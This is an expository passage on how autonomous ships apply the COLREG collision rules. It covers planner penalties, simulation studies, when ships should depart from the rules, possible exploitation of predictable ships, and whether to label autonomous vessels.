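Most planning software compares many possible tracks and picks the one with the lowest total penalty for delay, fuel use, closeness to other ships and other factors. That total must also include readability, which depends on how course changes are penalised. If the penalty is the square of each course change, a single 30° turn adds 900 and six 5° turns add only 150 in total, so the software picks the series of small turns that Rule 8 discourages. If the penalty is the square root, the single turn adds about 5.5 and the six small ones about 13.4. A penalty that rises steeply at first and then flattens therefore favours one clear turn.

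Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019) used a nonlinear penalty on changes of course and speed to favour manoeuvres that are easy to observe in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*. The top layer of their planner finds an energy-saving route around fixed obstacles, the middle layer applies COLREG to moving ships, and the bottom layer handles emergencies.

The middle layer also commits the ship to a side. In a crossing, it penalises positions ahead of the stand-on ship and rewards positions behind it. In a head-on meeting, it favours passing port side to port side. The software starts treating another ship as an encounter when CPA is below 900 metres and TCPA is at most 270 seconds. It stops only when CPA reaches 2,000 metres, when the closest point is more than 20 seconds in the past or when TCPA rises above 290 seconds. The gap between the starting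 and stopping values keeps the classification from switching back and forth. The middle layer replans only once a minute, partly to keep the ship predictable.

The planner avoided collisions in all three simulated scenarios, but it had perfect information about the other ships. Its designers chose settings that suit an 8-metre boat capable of 35 knots. If ship A waited until 270 seconds before the collision, when it would be 1.3 miles from ship B, a 30° turn would give a closest point of approach (CPA) of about a third of a mile.

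The bottom layer is the planner described in *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Eriksen, Breivik and colleagues, 2019). An earlier planner kept changing its planned manoeuvre because the radar data were noisy, and it assumed that the boat would turn at a constant rate, which is not how ships usually manoeuvre. The new planner builds each possible track from short turns, with straight legs after the later ones, so that the movement looks more like ordinary seamanship. It also adds a fixed penalty to any track that departs from the manoeuvre already under way, so that the boat doesn't change its manoeuvre in front of another ship for a slight improvement.

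The researchers tested this planner in the Trondheimsfjord in October 2017, against a 12-metre boat on a steady course at about 5 knots. In one head-on test, the radar's estimate of the boat's course often swung by more than 20°, but the planner still made one smooth turn to starboard. With swings that large, a small vessel may have to turn a long way before a radar user can be sure it has turned at all. In another head-on test, using AIS data, the planner made a smooth, large and easily visible turn to port, although Rule 14 requires a turn to starboard. A penalty on small turns can't prevent this, so a planner also needs a strong enough preference for the correct side.

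Some later researchers write the visible turn into a formal rule, which a manoeuvre either meets or breaks. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) tests learned policies against such rules. The give-way ship must change course detectably within a set time and end the risk of collision within twice that time. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* ranks legal duties by priority, where other planners add up weighted costs. With weighted costs, a manufacturer that adjusts the weight on fuel may change how the ship gives way. In the ranked system, a manufacturer can add its own preferences, but they can only narrow the set of lawful outcomes. In tests of seven encounters with two to four vessels, the researchers could show that whenever a vessel broke a rule, either a duty of higher or incomparable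 priority forced it to, or no available manoeuvre would have satisfied the rule.

A minimum turn is an all-or-nothing condition, which some optimisation methods handle badly because they need penalties that change smoothly. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating sample tracks and applying a penalty that jumps when a track breaks a traffic rule. The planner also predicts how other vessels will respond to its own vessel. Two scaled prototypes completed head-on and crossing encounters outdoors without collisions or rule violations. The planner is intended for Amsterdam's canals, where a boat often has no room to turn 30°.

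A ship must also be able to make the turns its software plans. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) gives simulated ships temporary waypoints chosen according to the rules. The ships followed these closely except where the turns were sharp. In one set of simulations, a container ship complied with the rules 95% of the time and a tanker 85%. The tanker fell short mostly in crossings where it had to give way.

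*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026), from Texas A&M University and the classification society ABS, describes a planner with no term for readability. The planner uses COLREG to choose which side to pass on, then picks the safe velocity on that side that is closest to the ship's planned velocity. In two simulated encounters, the ship stayed at least 550 metres, or 0.3 miles, from the others. If ship A had to leave that much room for B and applied the same principle, it would turn by about 3° and slow by two-thirds of a knot. The ships would get past each other and A would turn to the correct side, but B's officer would see almost no change in A's movement. The planner also recalculates ten times a second, and nothing in its objective discourages a string of small adjustments.

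### How settings changed the manoeuvre in the Lighthouse simulations

In a project run by the Swedish maritime research body Lighthouse, Weber and colleagues tested what happens when autonomous ships use different settings. Most of the simulations used Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), which the marine technology company Wärtsilä was developing to advise officers on crewed ships. AIM normally suggests a manoeuvre and waits for the officer to accept it. The researchers switched on automatic acceptance, so the simulated ships steered themselves.

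When AIM acts depends on the TCPA at which it looks for a manoeuvre and on the safety domain, an off-centre oval around the ship that other ships should stay out of. In a coastal crossing near the Danish island of Anholt, the researchers set the TCPA to 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes. They expected later manoeuvres to be larger, but AIM also suggested different kinds of manoeuvre. A nearby navigation mark probably influenced the result.

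They then kept the TCPA at 12 minutes and varied the safety domains in an open-sea crossing. A container feeder at 20 knots had to give way to a chemical tanker at 14.5 knots.

| Feeder's domain, ahead | Tanker's domain, ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 miles | 0.39 miles | The feeder turned with the ships 4.8 miles apart |
| 1.0 mile | 1.0 mile | The feeder turned at 5.4 miles |
| 1.0 mile | 2.0 miles | The feeder turned at 4.9 miles, and the tanker also turned, at 2.0 miles |
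| 0.37 miles | 1.0 mile | The feeder turned to starboard, the tanker did the same, and the feeder turned back to port |

The last run began with the feeder on course to pass half a mile ahead of the tanker. The feeder's software alternated between treating the tanker as a danger and ignoring it. In the last two runs the tanker, which was the stand-on ship, turned because the feeder was about to enter the tanker's larger domain. An officer on the feeder who had expected the tanker to hold its course would have had to make a new plan.

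Weber and colleagues also found that turns based on the safety domain might be too slight for the stand-on ship to notice. The domain specifies only how close another ship may come, so a turn can satisfy it and still be hard to see from outside. SHIPMAN, a simulation program from the firm SEAMADE, steers the give-way ship towards a point behind the stand-on ship, as an officer would, and produced a more distinct turn.

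Overtaking went worse. The outcome depended on the ships' domains and starting positions, and the overtaken ship never held its course and speed. Ships meeting head-on in open water all passed safely. With shallow water on one side, the ship nearest the shallows turned either to starboard or, against Rule 14, to port, depending on the settings.

Some of the trouble arose because AIM, after each manoeuvre, treated the new route as the one to follow and kept no record of the encounter that had caused the change. In one crossing, the stand-on ship turned to port and the give-way ship slowed down to let it pass. The stand-on ship's software then checked its new route against the traffic, detected an apparent new threat, and turned the ship to port again. Rule 8's check until the other ship is "past and clear" depends on remembering which ship was giving way and why. A ship that swung past its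 new heading during a large turn could also briefly look like a threat and trigger a manoeuvre by the other ship. The researchers suggest that autonomous ships may need to wait while another ship is turning quickly.

In the final tests, three autonomous ships met in each of three coastal scenarios that human navigators had handled in an earlier project. The researchers used TCPA settings of 12 or 18 minutes and small or large domains. In one scenario they also mixed AIM and SHIPMAN ships in six combinations, each with two sets of domains. The human navigators' tracks were orderly and similar to one another. Some combinations of settings produced tracks much like them, and others produced erratic ones.

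These results show that settings matter a great deal, but they don't show how often autonomous ships would confuse crews in practice. The researchers compared the three-ship tracks by eye. They ran unfinished advisory software in a mode its makers did not intend, and they say that simple coding errors may explain some of the behaviour. The weather was calm and the sensor data almost perfect, which probably made the task easier than it would be at sea. No human navigator took part in the same runs as the autonomous ships, so the study can't show whether a navigator would have misread them.

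### Whether "early" and "substantial" need numbers

Porathe argues that the law should stay general while the software is made precise. He says no list of distances and angles could cover every situation, and attempting one would make the text extremely long. Ships' handling and seafarers' training also change, and courts can interpret general wording in light of each case. He thinks developers should use AIS records and large simulations to work out what counts as "early" and "substantial" in the waters where a ship will operate.

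Local practice varies a lot. An officer on a ferry that crossed between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn at over 30 knots told Porathe that the crew kept out of other ships' way because the ferry was so fast and manoeuvrable. A single number for all ships would fit neither that ferry nor a loaded tanker.

Weber and colleagues want clear and universally accepted standards for autonomous ships, including a common set of rules and algorithms that reflects how professional mariners behave. Their simulations reveal a gap in Porathe's proposal. Developers can each make their own software precise and still program their ships with different assumptions about how other ships will behave. Human officers manage without agreed numbers because they have similar training and adapt as they watch, but two companies' programs may have neither advantage.

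For example, papers differ on the angle that separates a head-on meeting from a crossing. COLREG describes head-on courses only as opposite or nearly opposite. Eriksen and colleagues report that court decisions suggest a margin of 6° on either side, but they use a wider region of 22.5° to make their hybrid planner more robust. Patil and colleagues use 5° and note that others have used 15°. *Staying on Spec* (2026) uses 10°, measured from the ship's bow.

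Suppose two autonomous ships approach each other, and each sees the other 8° off the bow, one to port and the other to starboard. The ship that sees the other to port counts a meeting as head-on only within 5° of the bow, so it treats this one as a crossing and holds its course. The other ship uses a 10° limit, so it treats the meeting as head-on and turns to starboard, as Rule 14 requires both ships to do in a head-on meeting. They will probably still pass safely, because one of them has turned. But to a person supervising the second ship, the first would appear to be ignoring Rule 14.

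Setting a number for one term in isolation doesn't work. Porathe cites guidance from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, to aim for a CPA of 2 miles in the open sea and 1 mile in restricted waters. In the crossing of A and B, a CPA of 2 miles requires a turn of about 41° at the start or 90° ten minutes later. A rule that defined a "substantial" turn as 30° would allow too small a turn in both cases. It would also require a ship in a narrow channel to turn 30° even if it could pass safely by slowing down.

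Numbers taken from existing traffic have other drawbacks. Weber and colleagues cite an analysis of 13 days of AIS data from Norwegian waters, in which ships acted 18 to 20 minutes before the closest point on average and passed about 0.6 miles apart, with wide variation. Ship A could achieve that distance by turning just 12° at the start. Averages from different encounters can't be combined this precisely, but software trained to copy passing distances could easily learn turns that are safe but hard to see. AIS data also leave out the weather, radio conversations and boats without AIS, and they include manoeuvres by officers who were breaking the rules. Zhang and colleagues mention an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which violations of COLREG were the largest contributing factor.

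Fuzzy logic is a middle option between a fixed threshold and a general word. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that combines distance, relative speed and manoeuvrability into a degree of avoidance, such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust". This resembles how an officer weighs a situation, but Weber and colleagues warn that such systems are harder to test. A recommendation to "slightly adjust" may also conflict with Rule 8, because another officer is likely to miss a slight adjustment.

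The two positions are partly compatible. Porathe objects to numbers in the law, and Weber and colleagues accept that fixed values would not suit every area and condition. Regulators could leave COLREG as it is and set common minimums for navigation software, such as the smallest turn in open water at a given range, with different values for confined waters and less manoeuvrable ships. Deck officers would not have to learn these values. However, Weber and colleagues cite a survey of officers which concluded that clearer definitions would be necessary if COLREG is to apply to autonomous ships unamended. The minimums would have to be close to what good officers already do, because crews will judge an autonomous ship's turn against the turns they have seen from other ships.

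## When an autonomous ship should depart from the rules

Good officers depart from the ordinary steering rules in some encounters, as COLREG allows and sometimes requires. An autonomous ship needs a way to recognise when a departure is right, and the departure has to make sense to officers on other ships who expected it to follow the rules.

### Rule, custom and announced plan

A ship can depart from the letter of a rule, from local custom or from its own announced plan. Breaking a rule can surprise any trained officer, while breaking a custom surprises only people who know the waters, and changing an announced plan surprises only those who received it.

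An autonomous ship can depart from its announced plan without departing from the rules. Suppose it tells a ferry by radio that it will turn and pass behind the ferry. A fishing boat then appears on the side it was going to turn towards, so the ship slows down instead. It is still giving way as Rule 15 requires, but the ferry's officer still expects it to turn.

COLREG attaches few duties to announced plans, but Rule 9(e) does so for overtaking in a narrow channel. If the ship ahead would have to make room, the overtaking ship must signal its intention. The ship ahead signals back if it agrees, then makes room. If the overtaking ship changes its plan after that, the ship ahead will already have moved.

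Local law is different from local custom. Rule 1(b) lets authorities make special rules for harbours, rivers and similar waters. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* contains several. On the Great Lakes and certain American rivers, for example, a power-driven ship crossing a river must keep clear of one going up or down it, whichever side the other ship is on. A ship that does so is following the rules for those waters, and its software only needs data on where those waters begin. Custom is harder to program, because nobody has to write it down and crews may drop it at any time.

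### What Rules 2 and 17 require

*COLREG (2026)*, the current printed edition, keeps both paragraphs of Rule 2. Under paragraph (a), the rules don't excuse a ship, its owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglecting the rules or any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by special circumstances. Under paragraph (b), officers must take account of all dangers and special circumstances, including the limitations of the ships involved, that may make a departure from the rules "necessary to avoid immediate danger". A ship may not depart from the rules just to save fuel or time.

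Porathe reads the two paragraphs together as an order to always follow the rules and to deviate from them when an accident would otherwise happen. After a collision, there is a good chance that the officer has broken one or both. The rule sets no distance or time at which the officer should stop following the rules.

Courts fill in some of the detail afterwards. Philip Roche, a partner at the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, concludes from English litigation over a collision between the tanker *Alexandra 1* and the container ship *Ever Smart* that experienced officers may not be able to tell easily which ship must give way, and that good seamanship is not a fixed standard. A programmer therefore can't look up the "ordinary practice of seamen" and copy it into the software.

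Rule 17 is more definite. It takes the stand-on ship through three stages:

- It must hold its course and speed.
- It may act as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not taking appropriate action.
- It must act, in whatever way will best help, once the ships are so close that the give-way ship can't avoid a collision alone.

The give-way ship has to keep clear throughout. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) told mariners that the new 1972 rules would let the stand-on ship act somewhat earlier than the rules then in force did. This gave the stand-on ship more discretion, but also made it more likely to act at the same moment as a late give-way ship.

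The earlier crossing of ships A and B shows why that matters. A, heading north, must give way to B, heading west, and they will collide in 20 minutes if neither acts. Suppose B is autonomous and A has done nothing after ten minutes, when the ships are 2.8 miles apart. A is late, but its officer may be about to turn. As before, the figures treat each turn as instantaneous.

| What B does | Closest distance if A holds | Closest distance if A turns 30° to starboard at the same moment |
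|---|---|---|
| Holds | Collision in 10 minutes | 0.7 miles |
| Turns 30° to starboard | 0.7 miles | 1.4 miles |
| Turns 30° to port | 0.7 miles | Collision in about 7 minutes |

If the give-way ship (A) does nothing, the stand-on ship (B) can turn either way with equal effect. If A turns to starboard, a starboard turn by B doubles the passing distance, while a port turn exactly cancels A's turn and makes the collision happen sooner. Under Rule 17(c), a power-driven stand-on ship that acts early in a crossing must therefore avoid turning to port for a ship on its port side, if circumstances allow. This works because give-way ships usually turn to starboard. If A turned to port instead, a starboard turn by B would cancel it.

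The start of the last stage depends on how quickly A can turn or stop, which B's software has to estimate from outside. The hybrid planner of Eriksen and colleagues works without this estimate. Its middle layer holds course whenever the boat is the stand-on vessel, but its bottom layer is free to manoeuvre and does so if the other vessel comes close enough. In simulation, some of the vessels it avoided were ignoring COLREG. But the planner acts on distance and safety margins, without separately judging whether the other vessel has failed to give way, so it does not distinguish the stage at which the boat may act from the stage at which it must.

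*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* leaves out both later stages, describing a stand-on vessel as one that keeps its course and speed until the situation is resolved. This doesn't affect its rule tests, because the autonomous vessel always gives way in them. But a ship built to that description alone would hold its course until it collided with a give-way ship that never turned.

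### The argument for strict compliance

The argument for giving autonomous ships little discretion has four steps:

1. Officers plan on the assumption that other ships will follow COLREG.
2. When a ship departs from COLREG, they have to work out why before they can predict what it will do next.
3. They can often guess another officer's reasons, but they have little basis for guessing a program's.
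4. A departure by an autonomous ship therefore costs other ships more than the same departure by a crewed ship, so the autonomous ship should depart less often.

Porathe suggests that if people know autonomous ships always follow COLREG, they can learn how these ships behave, whereas they always have to be wary of misunderstandings and violations by crewed ships. This benefit depends on people knowing which ships are autonomous. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of collisions in which violations of COLREG were the largest contributing factor. That is also a reason to follow the rules, though it doesn't show that justified departures are dangerous.

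Officers base their plans only partly on COLREG. Dreyer, in *Safe Vessel Operations*, describes collision avoidance as a coordination game, in which navigators on different ships must independently choose actions that fit together. What other navigators usually do therefore matters as much as what the law requires. Navigators feel pressure to follow convention to avoid a collision, and to follow the law to avoid prosecution if one happens. Dreyer warns that an autonomous ship that is "too strict" about the legal reading might at times make an encounter dangerous. This warning comes from earlier work. Dreyer's own interviews, with two fast-ferry captains and six pilots in Norway, were about safe speed, but they do show a gap between law and practice. Legal scholars treat visibility as the most important factor in choosing a safe speed, while the navigators would not rank it above the other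 factors without knowing the situation.

A ship can also follow COLREG strictly and still surprise people by applying a different rule from the one they expect. Porathe gives the example of fog, in which Rule 19 applies and neither ship is the stand-on ship. If an autonomous ship in clear air approaches a ship hidden in a fog bank and picks it up on an infrared camera, its software might treat the two as in sight of each other and hold course. But the officer in the fog, who has only a radar echo, expects the autonomous ship to manoeuvre.

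Strict compliance with COLREG sometimes means departing from the usual rules, because a ship that held its course into a collision would break Rules 2 and 17. The argument for strict compliance supports a high threshold for departing, and it is strongest when the other ship's crew cannot see the reason for the departure.

### Seven navigators and a ship that broke the rules

There is little direct evidence about how navigators respond to such behaviour. For *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems*, a master's thesis at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, Baldvinsson (2025) put seven experienced navigators in a high-fidelity simulator, where they had close encounters with a vessel that departed from established norms. Baldvinsson measured their manoeuvres and their minimum distance from the other vessel, and tracked their eye movements. The navigators also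 rated their workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, and gave interviews afterwards.

All seven navigators thought the other vessel was breaking the rules. They generally had little trust in it and found it harder to keep track of the situation. They changed how they manoeuvred from one scenario to another. The time they spent looking at the main controls and instrument displays was correlated with how long they spent manoeuvring and how close the vessels came. One navigator used the VHF radio, and Baldvinsson suggests that the outcome of such a call may affect how predictable the other vessel seems.

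Navigators who reported more effort tended to spend less time actively manoeuvring (rank correlation −0.54, p = 0.045). They may have found it tiring to watch and wait, or they may have put their effort into deciding on one good manoeuvre. The correlation is weaker evidence than the p-value implies. With seven pairs of figures, a correlation of this size would have a p-value of about 0.2. A value of 0.045 fits about 14 pairs, which suggests that each navigator contributed two, and results from the same person are not independent.

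The interviews are more informative than the correlations. They support the idea that a ship quickly loses the trust of others when it departs from the rules without explanation. They can't show that navigators would judge software more harshly than a person, because autonomous vessels came up only as a hypothetical. And since every participant saw the vessel as non-compliant, the study can't show whether they would have accepted a departure with an obvious reason, such as a turn to avoid a capsized boat.

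### Where the rules conflict or nobody follows them

Rule 17 assigns duties to "one of two vessels", but traffic often includes a third. Add a ship C to the original crossing, four miles west and four miles north of A, heading east at 12 knots. A is now the autonomous ship. It can't both give way to B, on its starboard side, as it must, and hold its course for C, which is on its port side and must give way to it. B has a similar conflict because it should hold its course for A but turn for C, which it is meeting head-on.

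The table shows A's options at the start, 20 minutes before all three ships would meet. It assumes that B holds its course, and that C either turns 30° to starboard to pass behind A or does nothing.

| What A does | Closest distance to B | To C, if C turns | To C, if C does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Collision | 1.5 miles | Collision |
| Turns 30° to starboard | 1.5 miles | 2.8 miles | 1.5 miles |
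| Slows to 6 knots | 1.8 miles | 0.4 miles | 1.8 miles |

Whether A turns or slows, it gives way to B but breaks its duty to keep its course and speed for C. Turning leaves plenty of room whatever C does. Slowing leaves slightly more room from B but disrupts C's most likely manoeuvre, a turn to pass behind A that relies on A continuing at 12 knots. When duties conflict, the software should therefore compare both how many rules each option breaks and how it affects the plans that other officers have probably already made.

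If shallow water or a fourth ship blocks the turn to starboard, A may have to slow down anyway. Porathe uses a picture of traffic off Skagen, at the northern tip of Denmark, on a November afternoon in 2018 to show how giving way to one ship can create a conflict with another, starting an unpredictable cascade. He thinks software might cope if every ship there were autonomous, but sees an evident risk when people control many of them.

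Custom can cause a conflict even when only two ships are involved. Porathe reports that ferries crossing the Sound between Helsingborg in Sweden and Helsingør in Denmark customarily keep out of the way in most situations. Suppose an autonomous ship heading north through the Sound meets a ferry heading west from Helsingborg. COLREG requires the autonomous ship to give way, so it turns 30° to starboard to pass behind the ferry. At the same moment, the ferry's officer follows custom and turns 30° to port to pass behind the autonomous ship. If their speeds are equal, the turns cancel out, as they did for A and B, and the ships are on a collision course again.

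It would be no better for the autonomous ship to adopt the custom and wait for the ferry to move. A relief officer on the ferry might follow COLREG and hold course, and under Rule 2(a) the autonomous ship would have no excuse for failing to give way. Because the custom suggests that the ferry may turn, the autonomous ship can instead make its own turn earlier, so that the ferry's officer sees it before deciding, and then check whether the ferry moves.

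Human navigators sometimes depart from the rules as a courtesy. *Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels (2023)* notes that a navigator may set aside a priority rule to make another vessel's movement easier and keep the situation safe. This often works between two experienced officers. If an autonomous ship did the same, it might look like a fault, and the other officer could respond by holding back as well.

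### Whether others could exploit a predictable ship

People might take advantage of a ship known to follow the rules or always to yield. In *Hybrid Navigation Acceptability and Safety*, Clement, Dubromel and colleagues (2024) argue that human navigators sometimes deviate from the rules, while current COLREG-compliant software follows them whatever the other navigator intends. In "a potential future scenario", malicious people could therefore divert or even hijack fleets of autonomous vessels by manipulating what the software treats as true. As a remedy, they propose epistemic reasoning, which means reasoning about what others know, believe and want. It matters most when not everyone involved is trying to avoid a collision efficiently.

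The paper doesn't describe how an attack would work, but a fast boat could take up a position ahead and to starboard of an autonomous ship, on a steady bearing. The ship would have to give way and might turn 30° to starboard. The boat could then speed up, take the same position relative to the new course, and force another turn. After four turns, the ship would be heading 120° away from its route, having obeyed Rule 15 each time. A human officer would probably have become suspicious by the second turn.

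This danger has been argued for but not observed. *Hybrid Navigation Acceptability and Safety* is a position paper and reports no such incident or experiment. Its first simulations couldn't test the idea, because they replay the recorded tracks of real ships and add autonomous vessels that must avoid them. The recorded ships can't respond to the autonomous vessels, so they can't take advantage of them.

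Delay is a more ordinary form of exploitation. Suppose the officer of a give-way ship thinks an autonomous stand-on ship will eventually move by itself. Let *p* be the probability that it will, and let a collision cost *C* times as much as giving way. If the officer had to decide once and for all, holding on would be cheaper only if

(1 − *p*)*C* < 1.

If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as a detour, then to justify holding course an officer would have to be more than 99.999% sure that the autonomous ship will give way. Nobody could be that sure of another human officer, and a thousand uneventful meetings with the same software would not justify that confidence either. But the officer can put off the decision. There is little harm in waiting three minutes to see whether the autonomous ship moves, and giving way late if it doesn't.

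A stand-on ship that acts as soon as Rule 17 allows is safer if the other ship's officer has fallen asleep, but it rewards an officer who is waiting for it to move. Randomising the ship's response would remove that reward but make the ship harder for everyone else to predict. It is probably better to keep the manoeuvres predictable and discourage exploitation in other ways, for example by keeping sensor records that could support a legal claim and alerting a remote operator when one vessel forces the ship to turn several times.

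### When a stop surprises other ships

A fallback state protects the autonomous ship when it can no longer operate within its approved limits. Stopping is an obvious choice, and Rule 8 sometimes requires it too. But in dense traffic, stopping can create a hazard because other ships have planned their movements around a ship that was moving.

In the crossing of A and B, suppose that B is autonomous and that A's officer turns 30° to starboard at the start, to pass 1.5 miles behind it. Eight minutes later, B loses its link to shore and stops. Assume, for simplicity, that it stops instantly. A is now on course to pass about 150 metres from B in about 15 minutes. In open water, that gives the officer plenty of time to react, provided they notice that B has stopped. In a strait where every distance is a quarter as large, A would reach B in less than four minutes.

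Like any change of speed, the stop is also hard to recognise. An officer who sees a ship slow down for a ferry ahead can understand why, but can't see that a ship has lost its data link. The officer on A may conclude that B is giving way and alter course to pass ahead of it, just as B's operators restore the link and resume the voyage.

COLREG's category of vessels "not under command" might help. It covers a vessel that "through some exceptional circumstance" can't manoeuvre as the rules require, and other power-driven ships must keep out of its way. A ship with a broken rudder plainly qualifies. It is less clear whether a ship qualifies when its engine and rudder work but its software has blocked its own use of them. If it doesn't, it keeps its ordinary duties even when stopped, because a ship counts as underway unless anchored, tied to the shore or aground. For example, it could still have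 to give way to a ship approaching from starboard while drifting in a shipping lane.

Stopping can be dangerous for the autonomous ship too. The navigators Dreyer interviewed considered a speed safe if it left them in control, and stressed that a ship that slows too much can't steer. Many thought that 5-knot limits in some Norwegian ports made ships less safe, because wind and current push a slow ship off its track. If they foresaw several close encounters, they would slow down well beforehand and let the traffic clear. Slowing down in the middle of the traffic makes the ship drift more when the situation is already difficult.

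An autonomous ship should therefore, where possible, enter its fallback state before it reaches dense traffic. If the fault occurs during an encounter, the best response depends on what still works. A ship that has lost its sensors may have no safer choice than to stop. One that has lost only its link to shore could often hold its course until the other ship is clear and then stop, which would avoid surprising the other ship's officer. Its approval would have to allow this.

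### Conditions for departing

Rule 2(b) permits a departure that is necessary to avoid immediate danger. When three ships meet, their duties may also conflict, leaving no option that fully complies with the rules. The sources disagree about other departures. Dreyer wants software to include the conventions by which navigators apply the rules. Porathe suggests also learning from local traffic data, but only within COLREG, and points out that some local habits are quite contrary to it. Clement and colleagues want software that can reason about intentions and about how people break the rules, which they say machine learning alone doesn't provide. For now, the argument for strictly following the rules is more persuasive when a departure would be for courtesy or convenience, because the harm from a misunderstanding can outweigh the benefit of avoiding a detour. It is least persuasive when another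 ship has already failed to act.

The stand-on ship may act only once the other ship's failure to give way is apparent, and it must act once the give-way ship can no longer avoid a collision alone. Eriksen and colleagues use a distance setting to decide when the stand-on ship acts. A better test would also look for signs that the other ship has begun to turn, since the worst outcomes come from two ships acting at once. If a ship must change a plan it has announced, it should do so before the other ship has started to manoeuvre around it.

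The most settled point is which way to turn. In a crossing, a stand-on ship that acts early should avoid turning to port for a ship on its port side. Under Rule 19, ships in restricted visibility should likewise avoid turning to port for a ship ahead of the beam, unless they are overtaking it, and avoid turning towards a ship abeam or behind the beam. Both rules apply only so far as circumstances allow. Shallow water to starboard may leave port as the only way to turn, and slowing down early may then be better than turning at all.

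A departure from the rules is easier for the other ship's officer to accept if they learn of it in time. Porathe argues for sharing the ship's intentions, and COLREG has sound signals for manoeuvres and for doubt about another ship's intentions or actions. But Rule 17 doesn't require the stand-on ship to wait for a reply before acting, and waiting may leave it too little time to turn.

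## Whether a ship should show that it is autonomous

COLREG has no light or shape that means "autonomous", so an officer who sees a power-driven ship at night may be unable to tell that software is choosing its turns. Researchers and seafarers disagree about whether the officer should know, partly because they treat several different facts as one.

### What a label could disclose

A label could disclose that software is choosing the manoeuvres, that somebody is controlling the ship from elsewhere, or that nobody is on board.

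| Fact | Example | Why another officer might want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Software is choosing the manoeuvres | *Genbu*, with its crew aboard | To predict when and how the ship will turn |
| Control is remote | A ship steered from shore, with a maintenance crew aboard | To know who will answer the radio, and that the link could fail |
| Nobody is on board | *Reach Remote 1*, with operators ashore | To know that no one there could pull a person out of the water |

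Porathe wants ships to carry a label showing the first fact. He defines "autonomous mode" as a computer program making and carrying out the navigation decisions, even if an officer is standing by on the bridge. *Genbu* could therefore show the label with its whole crew aboard, while a remotely controlled ship with nobody aboard would not.

Some Norwegian car ferries are harder to classify. *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* (Aalberg) describes an auto-crossing system that keeps the ferry on a set route by adjusting its course and speed. The system gives no collision warning and makes no evasive manoeuvres, so the officer has to keep a full watch and decide what to do about other ships. If this ferry needed a label, so would almost every ship on autopilot, and the label would soon mean very little. The label would be more useful if it meant that software is deciding how to avoid collisions,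 because the officer on the other ship is trying to predict those decisions.

The label would also have to change whenever the ship switched between autonomous and human control. Suppose an autonomous ship hands control to a person because of heavy traffic, and its special light goes out when another ship is three miles away. The officer on the other ship may think the light has failed, or may be too busy with the same traffic to notice.

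### The case for a label

Porathe argues that people tend to attribute human motives to machines, which gives them a simple but faulty understanding of how machines behave. He still expects people to learn how rule-following autonomous ships behave, if they can recognise these ships. He therefore proposes adding an "A" to the ship's AIS symbol on electronic charts or radar screens, and showing a purple light, visible from all directions, on the mast at night. COLREG doesn't use purple, and the car industry has discussed the same colour for self-driving cars.

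Porathe's example of fog, described earlier, suggests that these ships might still surprise people, because their sensors may not measure visibility as human eyes do. This is another reason for a label, which would warn officers that the ship may interpret the situation differently and that they should leave more room. But if the label means that the ship reliably follows the rules, officers can instead plan around it with more confidence.

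In the earlier worked example, the same 8° turn almost convinced an officer who already trusted the ship to give way, but not one who distrusted it. Labelling a ship as autonomous could make officers more or less trusting from the start, depending on the reputation of autonomous ships at the time.

People need experience with autonomous ships to judge their reputation. Aalberg found that crews on automated ferries came to trust their systems gradually, by using them and comparing them with their own standards of seamanship. Officers on passing ships can only watch, and if they assume that a person is steering, they learn nothing about the software from a good or bad manoeuvre.

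An "A" on the screen could also give officers a reason not to rely on a local custom. Ferry captains told Aalberg that cruise ships in their waters more or less expect a ferry to wait, even when the ferry is the stand-on ship. An autonomous ferry that held its course, as Rule 17 requires, would surprise a cruise ship's officer who took it for an ordinary ferry.

### The case for leaving the ship unmarked

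*Interaction Between Manned and Autonomous Ships* (2019) argues for a visible signal, but first sets out the option of not labelling autonomous ships. If an autonomous ship has the same duties as any other power-driven ship, officers should respond to it as they would to a crewed one, and a label might only tempt them to respond differently.

Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel (2022) surveyed deck officers for *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations*. Many officers commented that autonomous ships should count as ordinary vessels, and many wanted to know whether a ship was crewed. Hannaford and colleagues see a tension between these views, because officers who would treat the two kinds of ship alike should have no need to tell them apart.

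But some ships are easier to predict than others, even when their duties are the same. Officers who know that a certain fast ferry always keeps out of the way can plan for that, although COLREG doesn't require this of the ferry. Officers can likewise use the knowledge that software is steering a ship while still treating the ship as having its ordinary duties.

The risk of exploitation, though still hypothetical, is harder to dismiss. To force an autonomous ship off its route, or to make it move first when it is the stand-on ship, a crew has to know that the ship is autonomous. But leaving the ship unmarked would only partly protect it, because AIS broadcasts its name and local crews would soon recognise it. A sign that nobody is on board is probably riskier than a sign that software is steering, because it would also interest thieves.

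Officers might also take a special light as a claim to priority. Miyoshi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Rules Required for Operating Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, asked 130 captains, navigation officers and pilots how COLREG should classify an autonomous ship. Of these, 81.5% chose "power-driven vessel". The other 24 chose a category that ordinary power-driven ships must keep clear of, such as "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre". For remotely controlled ships, 32 people, about a quarter, chose such a category. Since some professionals would give these ships priority, some may also assume that a ship showing a purple light has it.

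### What COLREG allows

COLREG Rule 20 forbids extra lights between sunset and sunrise unless they can't be mistaken for the prescribed lights, don't obscure them and don't interfere with the lookout. A shipowner could therefore probably fit a purple light today. But it would have no meaning under COLREG, and an officer who had never heard of it would have to guess what it meant. Turquoise, another colour under discussion, would be riskier because it is close to the bluish green that COLREG permits for starboard sidelights.

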